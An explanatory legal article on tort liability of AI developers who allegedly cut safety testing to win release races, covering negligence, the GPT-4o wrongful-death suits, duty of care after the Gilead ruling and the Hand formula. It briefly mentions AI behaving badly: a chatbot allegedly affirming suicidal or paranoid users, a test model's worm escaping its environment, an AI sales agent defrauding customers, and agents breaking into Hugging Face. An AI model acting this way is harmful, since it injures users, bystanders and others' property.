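# Tort liability of AI developers for harm caused by racing to release frontier systems

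## What a release race is and who bears its risks

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever harmed them and recover money for the loss. It does not require a contract, so a pedestrian can sue the driver who hit her even if the two had never met. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case. Since 2025, bereaved families have asked California courts to apply it to the makers of AI chatbots. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave up safety testing to release a new model ahead of a competitor.

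Many of these claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. A traffic accident can illustrate its four elements. Suppose a driver reads a message at the wheel, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg.

- Duty: the law obliges drivers to take reasonable care toward other people on the road, and the cyclist is one of them.
- Breach: a reasonable driver does not read messages while driving.
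- Causation: the driver would have stopped in time had she been watching the road (but-for causation), and a collision is the sort of harm that makes reading at the wheel risky (proximate cause).
- Damage: the cyclist has a broken leg, a loss that courts compensate.

The claimant has to prove all four elements of negligence. A driver who reads her messages and hits nobody has committed no tort. Likewise, a company that releases an AI model after too little testing is not liable in negligence until someone is harmed.

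Strict liability does not require proof of breach. A manufacturer that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if it was careful. Claimants often plead both negligence and strict liability. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm drafted for an anonymous woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco, lists negligence and strict product liability as separate grounds. Rushing a release matters much more in a negligence case, because the jury has to look at how long the company tested and why it stopped, while in a strict liability case it looks mainly at the product.

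### Why two developers may both cut testing

A release race is a competition in which each developer gains by releasing before its rivals and so has a reason to shorten safety work. The racers are frontier developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described the problem early, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI.

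Companies ordinarily have reason to make their products safe because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts award damages, and regulators make rules. Askell and colleagues thought these reasons were weaker for AI than for most industries. Customers cannot inspect a neural network for hazards, and the developer may misjudge them too. In 2019, little regulation was aimed at AI. Some of the harm also falls on people who are not customers, so it does not reduce the developer's sales.

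Competition gives developers a further reason to release early whenever being first is worth more than being second. The first company to release can win customers who then find it inconvenient to switch, and it can secure scarce data, hardware and researchers before its rivals. A company that spends another month testing therefore pays the testers' salaries and may also lose its lead.

In a hypothetical race, developers A and B have similar models nearly ready. Releasing first is worth 100 and releasing second is worth 40. If both test for the same length of time, each has an even chance of releasing first, for an average of 70. A developer that cuts its testing short releases before one that does not, but it takes on an expected cost of 10 from lost reputation and lawsuits, and it exposes other people to an expected harm of 50.

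| | B tests in full | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests in full | A 70, B 70; harm to others 0 | A 40, B 90; harm to others 50 |
| A cuts testing | A 90, B 40; harm to others 50 | A 60, B 60; harm to others 100 |

Cutting back on testing raises A's payoff from 70 to 90 if A expects B to test in full, and from 40 to 60 if A expects B to cut back too. B reasons the same way, so both cut back and end up with 60, when they could have had 70 by both testing in full. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all would do better by cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

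Each developer loses 10, while people outside the two companies bear a total of 100. That 100 is the safety externality, the part of the expected harm from a release that falls on people other than the developer and that the developer does not pay for.

With the same numbers, cutting improves a developer's expected position by 30, whatever the rival does, and costs it 10, for a net gain of 20. If courts made each developer pay for a little more than 20 of the 50 it now leaves to others, cutting would stop being worthwhile for both A and B, even without an agreement between them. Liability could deter cutting without covering all the harm, as long as it was large enough and likely enough to outweigh the value of the lead.

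There is some reason to think this can work. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure have together made them bear more of the cost of their failures. They do not try to estimate how much of this is due to liability alone, and they doubt that liability would do as much for AI. Harms such as a general loss of trust in online sources are hard to attribute to any one company. A catastrophe could also cost more than a developer or its insurer can pay, and beyond that point the threat of a lawsuit no longer grows with the size of the harm.

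This result depends on the gap between the 100 from releasing first and the 40 from releasing second. If releasing second were worth 90, cutting testing would gain a developer only 5, less than the 10 it costs, and both would test in full. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of moving first may be weak or absent in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and wait to see what customers want. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they say they do not believe, to examine something close to the worst case.

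Not every race of this shape is bad for the public. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but their customers mostly benefit. A release race differs because it harms people outside the race in every cell of the table where at least one developer cuts.

### Users, bystanders and rivals

A shortened test can hurt the people who use the model, people who have nothing to do with it, and the developer's competitors.

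The market gives users at least some protection. Someone who knows that a chatbot is unreliable can choose another, and a developer that expects this has a reason to test. But this protection depends on what users know, and a new model has no track record at release.

Bystanders have no choice about bearing these risks. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as easily as the people in the car. Chatbots have already led to lawsuits over harm to bystanders. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to the suits described in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A bystander can also be a business.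 Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Rivals bear a different kind of loss from users and bystanders, as the table shows. When A alone cuts its testing, B's expected profit drops from 70 to 40. The 30 that B loses goes to A, which now has the customers B would have had. Economists call this shift of profit between competitors business stealing, and it is a loss to B but not to society. By contrast, nobody gains the 50 that users and bystanders lose. A rival's complaint that it lost the race is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the race did any damage. If the rival responds by cutting its own tests, the damage grows, and the additional harm falls on its users and other bystanders.

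### The launch of GPT-4o

The fullest account of a release race in court so far concerns GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024. It comes from complaints that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed in November 2025, which IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* summarises. According to the plaintiffs, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned that Google planned to unveil its Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and ordered GPT-4o released on 13 May. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to meet that date, whereas the evaluation of the earlier GPT-4 had run for months. They also say the company's preparedness team, which assesses the risks of new models, later described the process as "squeezed", and that several senior safety researchers resigned in protest.

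The release date is public record. The rest of that paragraph is allegation, and the plaintiffs will have to prove each part with documents and testimony: Altman's order and his reason for it, the months of planned tests, the single week allowed for them, and the link between the resignations and the launch. A one-day lead over Google can hardly have brought a technical advantage, so if the allegation is true, the benefit was presumably attention.

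In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with the user. The company admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. IBTimes UK prints this under a heading about the model's launch, but the update came eleven months later. The admission is evidence that OpenAI could release a flawed version of the model, but not of how long the company tested in May 2024.

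The families' lawyers also allege that GPT-4o was dangerous because OpenAI deliberately designed it to remember past conversations, imitate human empathy and affirm whatever the user felt. This claim fits a little awkwardly with the claim that testing was cut short. If OpenAI wanted these features, longer testing might have revealed the danger and changed nothing. If instead the company did not understand what it was releasing, the missing months of testing matter a great deal. Plaintiffs may plead both claims, and both can be partly true, but only the claim about testing concerns a race.

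### The main suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that GPT-4o gave him instructions, helped him draft a note and advised him against telling his parents about an earlier attempt. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their claims as strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, wrongful death, and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The UCL allows court orders against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

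The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, sued in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Their complaint is one of those filed in November that allege compressed testing.

Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT at first refused to advise Nelson about drugs and warned him of the risks, but began answering him as a doctor might after GPT-4o launched. They accuse OpenAI of skipping necessary tests to keep up with Google. They want damages and a court-ordered pause in the rollout of ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on users' medical records.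 The alleged change in ChatGPT's answers links the complaint unusually directly to the launch. If the chat logs confirm it, the parents will have a before-and-after comparison for the same user, which most claimants lack.

Kristie Carrier's suit, filed in San Francisco on 11 June 2026, is harder to tie to the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. Her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025. According to IBTimes UK, the suit alleges that Alice had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times since January 2024, and that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis service. Because that period began four months before GPT-4o came out, some of what the complaint describes may have happened on an older model, which rushing GPT-4o could not have affected. Carrier is asking for a jury trial and punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation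 to punish and deter conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

### The coordinated proceeding and OpenAI's defence

Most of these families are now before one judge. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits, including Raine and Shamblin, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (coordinated proceeding number 5431). Coordination lets one judge settle questions shared by suits from different counties, while each family keeps its own claim. The lawyers who requested it argued that the field had a "paucity of appellate authority", so separate courts might well contradict one another.

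OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. The order paused every included suit until a coordination trial judge took over, so Raine's suit, the oldest of the twelve, stopped with the others.

The petition covered eight suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces its breakdown, in which five suits concern deaths and two of the dead, Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, were minors. All eight complaints allege that OpenAI designed and distributed ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. Carrier's lawyers counted at least 18 related suits in June, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 on 1 December. That family's 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026,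 almost two years after the launch of GPT-4o. Even if every complaint is accurate, the number of suits therefore does not measure how many people the events of May 2024 injured.

OpenAI's main legal defence, according to Focal News, is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families cannot use strict product liability and must rely on negligence and their other claims, which would make the length of the testing central to the case again. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the press that Nelson's death was heartbreaking, that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT no longer available, and that the current safeguards can recognise distress and direct people to help.

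OpenAI has made a fuller version of the defence in a separate set of suits. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district say that OpenAI should have warned the police after its safety system flagged the killer's account. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal judge in California on 18 November to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that it had no duty to alert the police, that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, and that ChatGPT is a changing online service rather than a fixed, tangible product. These suits concern a failure to warn rather than a hurried launch, but OpenAI could use its arguments about duty and products equally well in the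 GPT-4o cases.

State governments have also sued, mostly with a different kind of lawsuit. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general said they had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of our kids". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states followed on 14 October. Florida seeks civil penalties and court orders as well as damages, so a victory there would not by itself settle what OpenAI owes a bereaved family in tort.

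### What the courts have decided

Courts have decided very little so far, and nothing about whether OpenAI is liable. On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit that Soelberg's estate had brought alongside the state case over his mother's death. He reasoned that both suits could go on because a model's part in a suicide is a different enough issue from its part in a killing. In San Francisco, Judge Ethan Schulman took over the coordinated proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported on 4 August that he had approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, and that Microsoft is also a defendant.

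The closest thing to a precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit against the maker of another chatbot. In May 2025, a federal court allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed but left open whether the chatbot was a product. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the parties then settled before the court reached the merits.

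KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the San Francisco families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No court appears to have ruled by then on duty, defect or causation in the GPT-4o suits, and no trial date appears to be public. On 17 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia.

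## Duty of care: to whom it is owed and whether it covers the timing of a release

A judge must decide whether OpenAI owed the injured person a duty of care before a jury can consider whether the company tested GPT-4o carefully enough. Duty is undisputed in most negligence cases, as Choi observed in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), but OpenAI is disputing it in the Tumbler Ridge suits. A developer accused of releasing a model too early has good reason to do the same, because a defendant that wins on duty avoids a jury trial.

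### The general rule and its exceptions

American courts start from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property, ordinarily owes reasonable care. This rule appears in section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the case law that judges often follow. A frontier developer owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

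Since 1872, section 1714 of California's Civil Code has made people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". It applies to those who create a danger or make someone's position worse. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning has done neither, so he generally has no duty to rescue the stranger.

Judges can make exceptions. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed what they should weigh:

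- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the claimant suffered an injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves
- whether liability would prevent future harm
- how heavy a burden the duty would put on defendants, and what it would do to the community
- whether insurance is available, and at what price

In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026), writing for the same court, stressed that judges must apply these factors to a whole category of conduct. One company's motives and internal debates do not count at this stage, so an exception protects every company in the category, including the worst.

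### A user, a stranger and an attacked company

The duty of care most easily covers users. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public expects people to confide in it, and a death is a certain and physical injury. The allegation that OpenAI shortened its tests to beat Google is also relevant to moral blame, since California courts have found blame where a defendant profits from a risk it created. Groban would require more than a profit motive, though, because nearly every business has one.

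California courts have also recognized duties of care to strangers. In *Kesner* (2016), employers and landowners owed a duty to people exposed to asbestos secondhand. In *Novartis* (2017), the maker of a brand-name drug owed adequate warnings to people who had taken another company's generic copy, because the copy had to carry the same label. But in *Vasilenko* (2017), a church that told visitors to park across a busy street owed no duty to a visitor hit by a car while crossing, because too much depended on the conduct of the visitor and the driver.

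The killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, after his long conversations with ChatGPT, falls somewhere between these cases. She was a stranger to OpenAI, and another person's crime was the immediate cause of her death. Courts seldom require anyone to prevent other people's crimes unless the defendant increased the danger. The plaintiffs suing over her death allege that OpenAI did.

It is less clear whether a developer owes a duty to more remote victims. Choi expects some courts to hold that it owes no duty to distant people whom it could not have foreseen at release, and others to treat the same problem as one of proximate cause. The choice matters because a ruling on duty covers a whole class of victims, while a ruling on proximate cause usually depends on the facts of one case.

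A company whose servers are attacked can rely on the part of the duty of care that protects property. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who ask a new model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think the developer could plausibly be liable to the machines' owners, even those who had never heard of the developer. Wiped drives look like property damage. If the intruders only copy files and the victim spends a week investigating, the developer will probably argue that the cost is pure economic loss, which courts seldom compensate, although they have made some exceptions for data breaches.

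### A drug company that released too late

The ruling that comes closest to addressing the timing of a release concerns Gilead Sciences, which allegedly waited too long to release a second version of its HIV medicine tenofovir. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first version, TDF, in October 2001. A month later Gilead applied to test the second, TAF, in people. It then ran a two-week trial in which 20 people took TAF and 10 took TDF.

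According to the plaintiffs, this trial confirmed that TAF worked as well as TDF at a much lower dose and with less risk to the kidneys, bones and teeth. Gilead nevertheless stopped developing TAF in 2004. It started again in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired. The plaintiffs say Gilead delayed TAF to protect sales of TDF, and that they meanwhile suffered injuries that TAF would have prevented. Gilead replies that the trial did not show TAF to be better, and that a better drug would have earned it an extra $1 billion.

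The plaintiffs conceded that TDF was not defective. They argued that Gilead had been careless in deciding when to release TDF's successor, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal let that claim proceed. On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court reversed that decision six to one, ending thousands of claims, as Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules* reports.

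Groban doubted that a manufacturer could ever be negligent in selling a product without a defect. He assumed without deciding that it could be, and asked whether the *Rowland* factors justified an exception.

Foreseeability weighed heavily in Gilead's favor. A company cannot foresee harm from holding back a drug unless it knows the drug is safer, and Groban thought no company could know this before large trials. He cited FDA estimates that only about a third of drugs in mid-stage trials advance to large ones, and only 25 to 30 percent of drugs in large trials advance further. The delay was also only loosely connected to the injuries, because TAF might have failed its trials, the FDA might have refused it, or a doctor might have prescribed TDF anyway.

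Policy considerations also weighed against a duty. Companies can have legitimate reasons for shelving a drug, such as spending the money on a disease that has no treatment. A duty might discourage them from studying backup drugs at all, for fear that promising early results would be used as evidence against them. It would also be expensive, since Gilead had estimated that finishing TAF's development would cost about $100 million. The only factor in the plaintiffs' favour was the certainty of their injuries.

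Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but wanted a simpler rule: anyone who sues a manufacturer over an injury from its product must prove a defect, whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability. Justice Evans, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had taken from the jury the factual question of what a company can know after an early clinical trial. Evans wrote that juries already decide difficult medical and asbestos cases, and that a company that owes a duty can still win by showing that it acted reasonably.

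### What the ruling means for releasing too early

A developer that releases a model too early is in almost the opposite position to Gilead. The HIV patients complained about a drug that nobody could buy yet, while the GPT-4o families complain about a model their relatives were using. Groban wrote that the decision does not affect ordinary claims over allegedly dangerous products, and he contrasted research decisions about an unfinished drug with "the safety of a product that actually reached the market".

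Groban's reasoning about foreseeability also applies differently to AI developers. Gilead could say it did not know that TAF was safer, because it had not run the large trials. A developer that skips tests also does not know how risky its model is, but it sells the model anyway, and its ignorance is a reason to have tested first. The user's injury also does not depend on whether a regulator would have approved the model or a doctor would have prescribed it. Groban himself saw a danger that the duty he rejected might push companies to rush out drugs that are safer for some patients and riskier for others.

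Claimants therefore probably do not need a special duty about timing. The developer already owes a duty of care when it releases a model, and whether it should have waited another month is a question of breach. The ruling does not settle this for AI, but little in it contradicts this view.

Developers can still use parts of Groban's reasoning. He distrusted juries to judge in hindsight how companies spend limited research money, and a developer could describe its choice of safety tests in the same terms. He was less worried about claims over defective products, because a jury can judge the product on fairly complete evidence from the time of sale. That evidence may be thin when developers race to release, though the developer is partly responsible for that.

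The defect requirement is probably more useful to developers. If Guerrero is right, and the majority came close to agreeing with her, a family cannot win against a manufacturer merely by proving that it raced to release the model. The family must show that the model was defective, for example because the risks of its design outweighed the benefits or because its warnings were inadequate. A company that tested for only a week but happened to release a model with no defect would not be liable, even if testing so briefly was reckless.

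*Gilead* would be a bigger obstacle for a family who argued that OpenAI had been slow to add a better safeguard to an otherwise acceptable model. Groban gave the example of a carmaker that does not install automatic emergency braking, though he left open whether the exception applies outside the drug industry. Gibson Dunn, in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, reads the decision as depending heavily on TAF not yet having been tested on a large scale or approved. On that reading, a developer that withheld a fully tested safeguard might still owe a duty. Evans feared that the majority had ruled out claims even after large trials, which would make the exception much wider.

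### Emotional harm and models that behave like wrongdoers

Developers owe a much more limited duty of care when a model causes no physical injury or property damage. Emotional distress is harder to verify than physical injury, and courts have traditionally required some physical impact or symptom as well, although Choi notes that they have relaxed this requirement somewhat. They have compensated people who watched a close relative die and families after an undertaker mishandled a relative's body, but in 2011 a New Jersey court rejected claims by vegetarians after a restaurant served them meat.

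Most of the GPT-4o suits described so far involve deaths, so this limit does not defeat them, but it would defeat many others. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the examples of a chatbot that talks to a child in a highly sexual way, leaving the child severely distressed, and an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan says the developer would owe neither victim a duty under existing law, even if it had carelessly failed to test for this behaviour. The law would treat the developer like a stock trader whose escaped parrot repeats plausible market tips, causing anyone who believes them to lose money.

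Ramakrishnan would have courts require developers to take reasonable care not to release models that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate civil wrongs, such as fraud or false imprisonment) if a comparable human did them. Liability would still be for negligence, so a developer that had tested properly for such behaviour would not have to pay. He does not propose a general duty to avoid causing distress, which might have let users sue OpenAI if they felt bereaved, as some said they did, when it withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025.

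In support of this, he notes that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. He thinks courts could hold them to that promise, although he admits that the victims may never have relied on it. He adds that judges have created new torts before when the law fell behind common moral views, as they did for invasions of privacy, and that they have been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant. If courts accepted the proposal, skipping tests for deception or manipulation would be legally risky even where the likely victims could lose only money or peace of mind.

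The comparison with a human is the weak point, because a false statement can be a lie, a careless remark or an honest mistake, depending on the speaker's state of mind. Ramakrishnan deals with this by imagining a human who says the same thing with the required intent. But if the court assumes that intent, an ordinary chatbot error about a bank's interest rates could look like fraud. Records of an agent planning to mislead a customer would help distinguish fraud from error, though many errors will leave no such records.

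California courts may also be unreceptive to the proposal at present. Ramakrishnan describes his ideas as modest extensions of existing law, but in *Gilead*, Groban counted it against the plaintiffs that neither they nor the dissent could find a case imposing the duty they wanted.

### Product or service

The defect requirement belongs to product liability, so whether it applies depends largely on whether a chatbot is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software in general is a product or a service. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it comes as part of a physical object such as a car. Choi points out that teams of people continually manage chatbots behind the scenes, which further complicates the question.

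OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service could therefore help the families. If a court accepted it, they would seem not to need to prove a defect and could rely directly on section 1714.

Classifying a model as a product could hurt some claimants. Ramakrishnan wants negligence to cover a developer that carelessly gives a highly dangerous but non-defective model to the wrong customer. If a California court classified that model as a product and followed Guerrero, the claim could fail because the model had no defect.

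*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida chatbot suit, has not settled the matter. Ramakrishnan treats the federal court's refusal to dismiss it as early evidence that victims of egregious chatbot behaviour can get their cases to a jury. He also implies that the court was the first to extend product liability to an AI model, whereas according to Mondaq it left the chatbot's status open. Both descriptions could be fair, because a judge hearing a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's facts as true and may provisionally accept a label that later evidence undermines.

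No higher court is likely to review that order, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* together with four related suits from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. So there will also be no appeal ruling in *Garcia* on whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, a protection OpenAI now claims in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

### Models that never leave the company

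Even if every court treated AI models as products, product liability would not cover some of the harm from a race, because it generally applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed commercially. The worm that escapes during testing, for example, comes from a model nobody has bought. Ramakrishnan lists other gaps, including models that a company uses only internally, many open-source releases, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model).

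A negligence claim does not require a sale. The developer creates the risk when it trains, stores or runs the model, and it owes care to the people whose computers an escaped worm could foreseeably reach. The defect requirement should not protect the developer here, since Groban tied that requirement to products a manufacturer put on the market. A developer racing to release may also rush the precautions it takes before using a model internally, and the people this endangers would have to sue in negligence.

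## Reasonable care: weighing a delay against the risk it would remove

OpenAI says it took reasonable care. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's complaint, the company said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. The family alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws). Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer had instead argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none.

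If the GPT-4o suits reach a jury, the parties will probably argue about how much testing was enough. A developer can always test for another week, so courts need a way to decide when stopping is reasonable.

### The Hand formula

The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (2d Cir. 1947), a federal appeals court decision about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, which would reduce the compensation the owner could collect from the companies that had let the barge drift.

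Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

This version fits a precaution that removes the whole risk. Testing removes only part of it, so the comparison has to be with the harm that the tests would avert:

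B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

For a release, P₀ is the chance of an accident if the developer releases now, P₁ is the chance if it tests first, L is the loss to other people, and B is the cost of waiting. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025), a guide for law students, likewise applies the formula to a specific precaution that the defendant failed to take. A claimant therefore has to name the tests the developer skipped and show what they would have cost and how much risk they would have removed, rather than say only that the developer was in a hurry.

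### Whether waiting is a precaution

Some scholars doubt that negligence law covers the decision to release a model. Ramakrishnan discusses one of them, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI. Weil argues that courts in negligence cases examine how carefully someone carried out an activity, not whether they should have done it. If a truck driver takes a long scenic route to the grocery store, he endangers more pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury find the detour negligent. Similarly, if nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's harmful behavior, Weil thinks a court could not identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

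Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can also count as a careless way of developing models. Courts have reasoned like this before. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan adds that social custom accepts scenic drives but not the release of a dangerous AI system on the grounds that the danger was hard to foresee.

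Ramakrishnan seems right about this. It is easier to claim that a developer should have delayed a model than that it should never have released it, because the claimant can point to a definite precaution, such as four weeks of particular tests. But if a company holds a finished model back for a month and nobody examines it, the delay imposes a burden without removing any risk.

### A four-week delay in numbers

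Suppose a frontier model that is ready for release has a 3% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $2 billion. Four more weeks of testing would let the developer find and fix two-thirds of the dangerous flaws, which would lower the chance to 1%. The delay would therefore reduce the expected harm by 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million.

The delay has three costs. The tests cost $5 million. Users go without the model for four weeks and lose $15 million in benefits, after subtracting what they would have paid and what they can get from other models. The developer also loses $60 million in profit from customers who sign up with a rival in the meantime. Whether releasing now is careless depends on which of these costs belong in B.

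| What counts as the burden | B | Harm averted | Releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | $5 million | $40 million | careless |
| Tests and users' lost benefit | $20 million | $40 million | careless |
| Tests and profit lost to the rival | $65 million | $40 million | reasonable |
| All three | $80 million | $40 million | reasonable |

The outcome depends on whether the $60 million counts. If it does, the developer would not have to run even a perfect test, because removing the entire 3% risk would avert $60 million of expected harm, which is less than $65 million.

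A developer can use the same method to decide when to stop testing. If the first two weeks of testing averted $35 million of the harm and the last two averted only $5 million, at a social cost of about $10 million, releasing after two weeks would be reasonable, even though more testing would have made the model a little safer.

Testing can also protect the developer. If the accident would do $250 million of damage to the developer's own systems, reducing its probability by two percentage points saves the developer $5 million on average, which covers the cost of the tests.

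The example shows which costs matter, but in practice nobody will know that the chance of an accident is 3% rather than 1% or 10%. With a social cost of $20 million, the tests are worth running if they lower the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point. Experts for the two sides could easily disagree by more than that, particularly about a new kind of model.

### Whether profit lost to a rival counts

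The argument for leaving out the $60 million has three premises:

1. The Hand formula is meant to make people take precautions that cost society less than the harm they avert.
2. If one person's loss is another person's equal gain, society as a whole has lost nothing.
3. When the developer waits, the rival gains the $60 million that the developer loses.

It follows that the $60 million is not part of the burden. It is business stealing, and B is $20 million.

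Many scholars accept the premise about the formula's purpose. *Harmful Precautions* (Perry, 2023) describes the predominant view as being that negligence liability should encourage efficient conduct. But Hand looked at the burden from the defendant's side. In a 1940 case about a car crash, he weighed the risk to others against the interest the defendant "must sacrifice to avoid the risk". In *Carroll Towing* he remarked that the barge must not be the bargee's prison. Perry concludes that Hand probably had only the defendant's own costs in mind, and that courts have mostly followed him.

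A developer could use this to its advantage. Its lost sales are clearly a cost to it, and Perry's main example seems to treat lost earnings as part of the burden. In it, a bus driver can slow down from 50 to 30 miles per hour at a cost to himself of $50, perhaps because he is paid by the ride, and slowing down spares pedestrians $500 of expected harm. On the traditional view, the burden of testing would include the developer's lost profit and leave out the users' lost benefit, which comes to $65 million.

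But Perry thinks the traditional view is mistaken. Suppose the passengers on the bus are doctors on their way to a hospital, and arriving late costs their patients $480. Slowing down then costs a total of $530 and saves only $500, yet the traditional formula still requires it. Perry would have courts count any costs to other people that the defendant could reasonably foresee. Courts would then also count the $15 million that users lose.

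He discusses precautions that harm others, but the same logic should apply to precautions that benefit them. A delay benefits the rival by $60 million. If a court counts a delay's effects on everyone, the rival's gain cancels out the developer's loss, and the burden is $20 million again. The bus driver's $50 is different if no other driver makes the rides he gives up, because then nobody gains what he loses.

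Another argument for this result does not rely on efficiency. *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, claims that courts do not let people excuse a risk by pointing to a benefit that only they enjoy. In its example, Arnold rents a bouncy house for his daughter's birthday, and it blows onto his neighbor's porch and does $2,000 of damage. The chance of this was one in a hundred, so the expected harm was $20, far less than the fun was worth. Arnold must pay anyway, unless bouncy houses are common in the neighborhood. Being first to market also looks like a benefit that only the developer enjoys.

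But the article classifies whole activities as private or public. It treats air travel as public, even though airlines profit from it, and courts do weigh costs and benefits for public activities. A developer would argue, with some justification, that a general-purpose AI model also belongs in the public category. The court would then still have to decide how to treat the $60 million.

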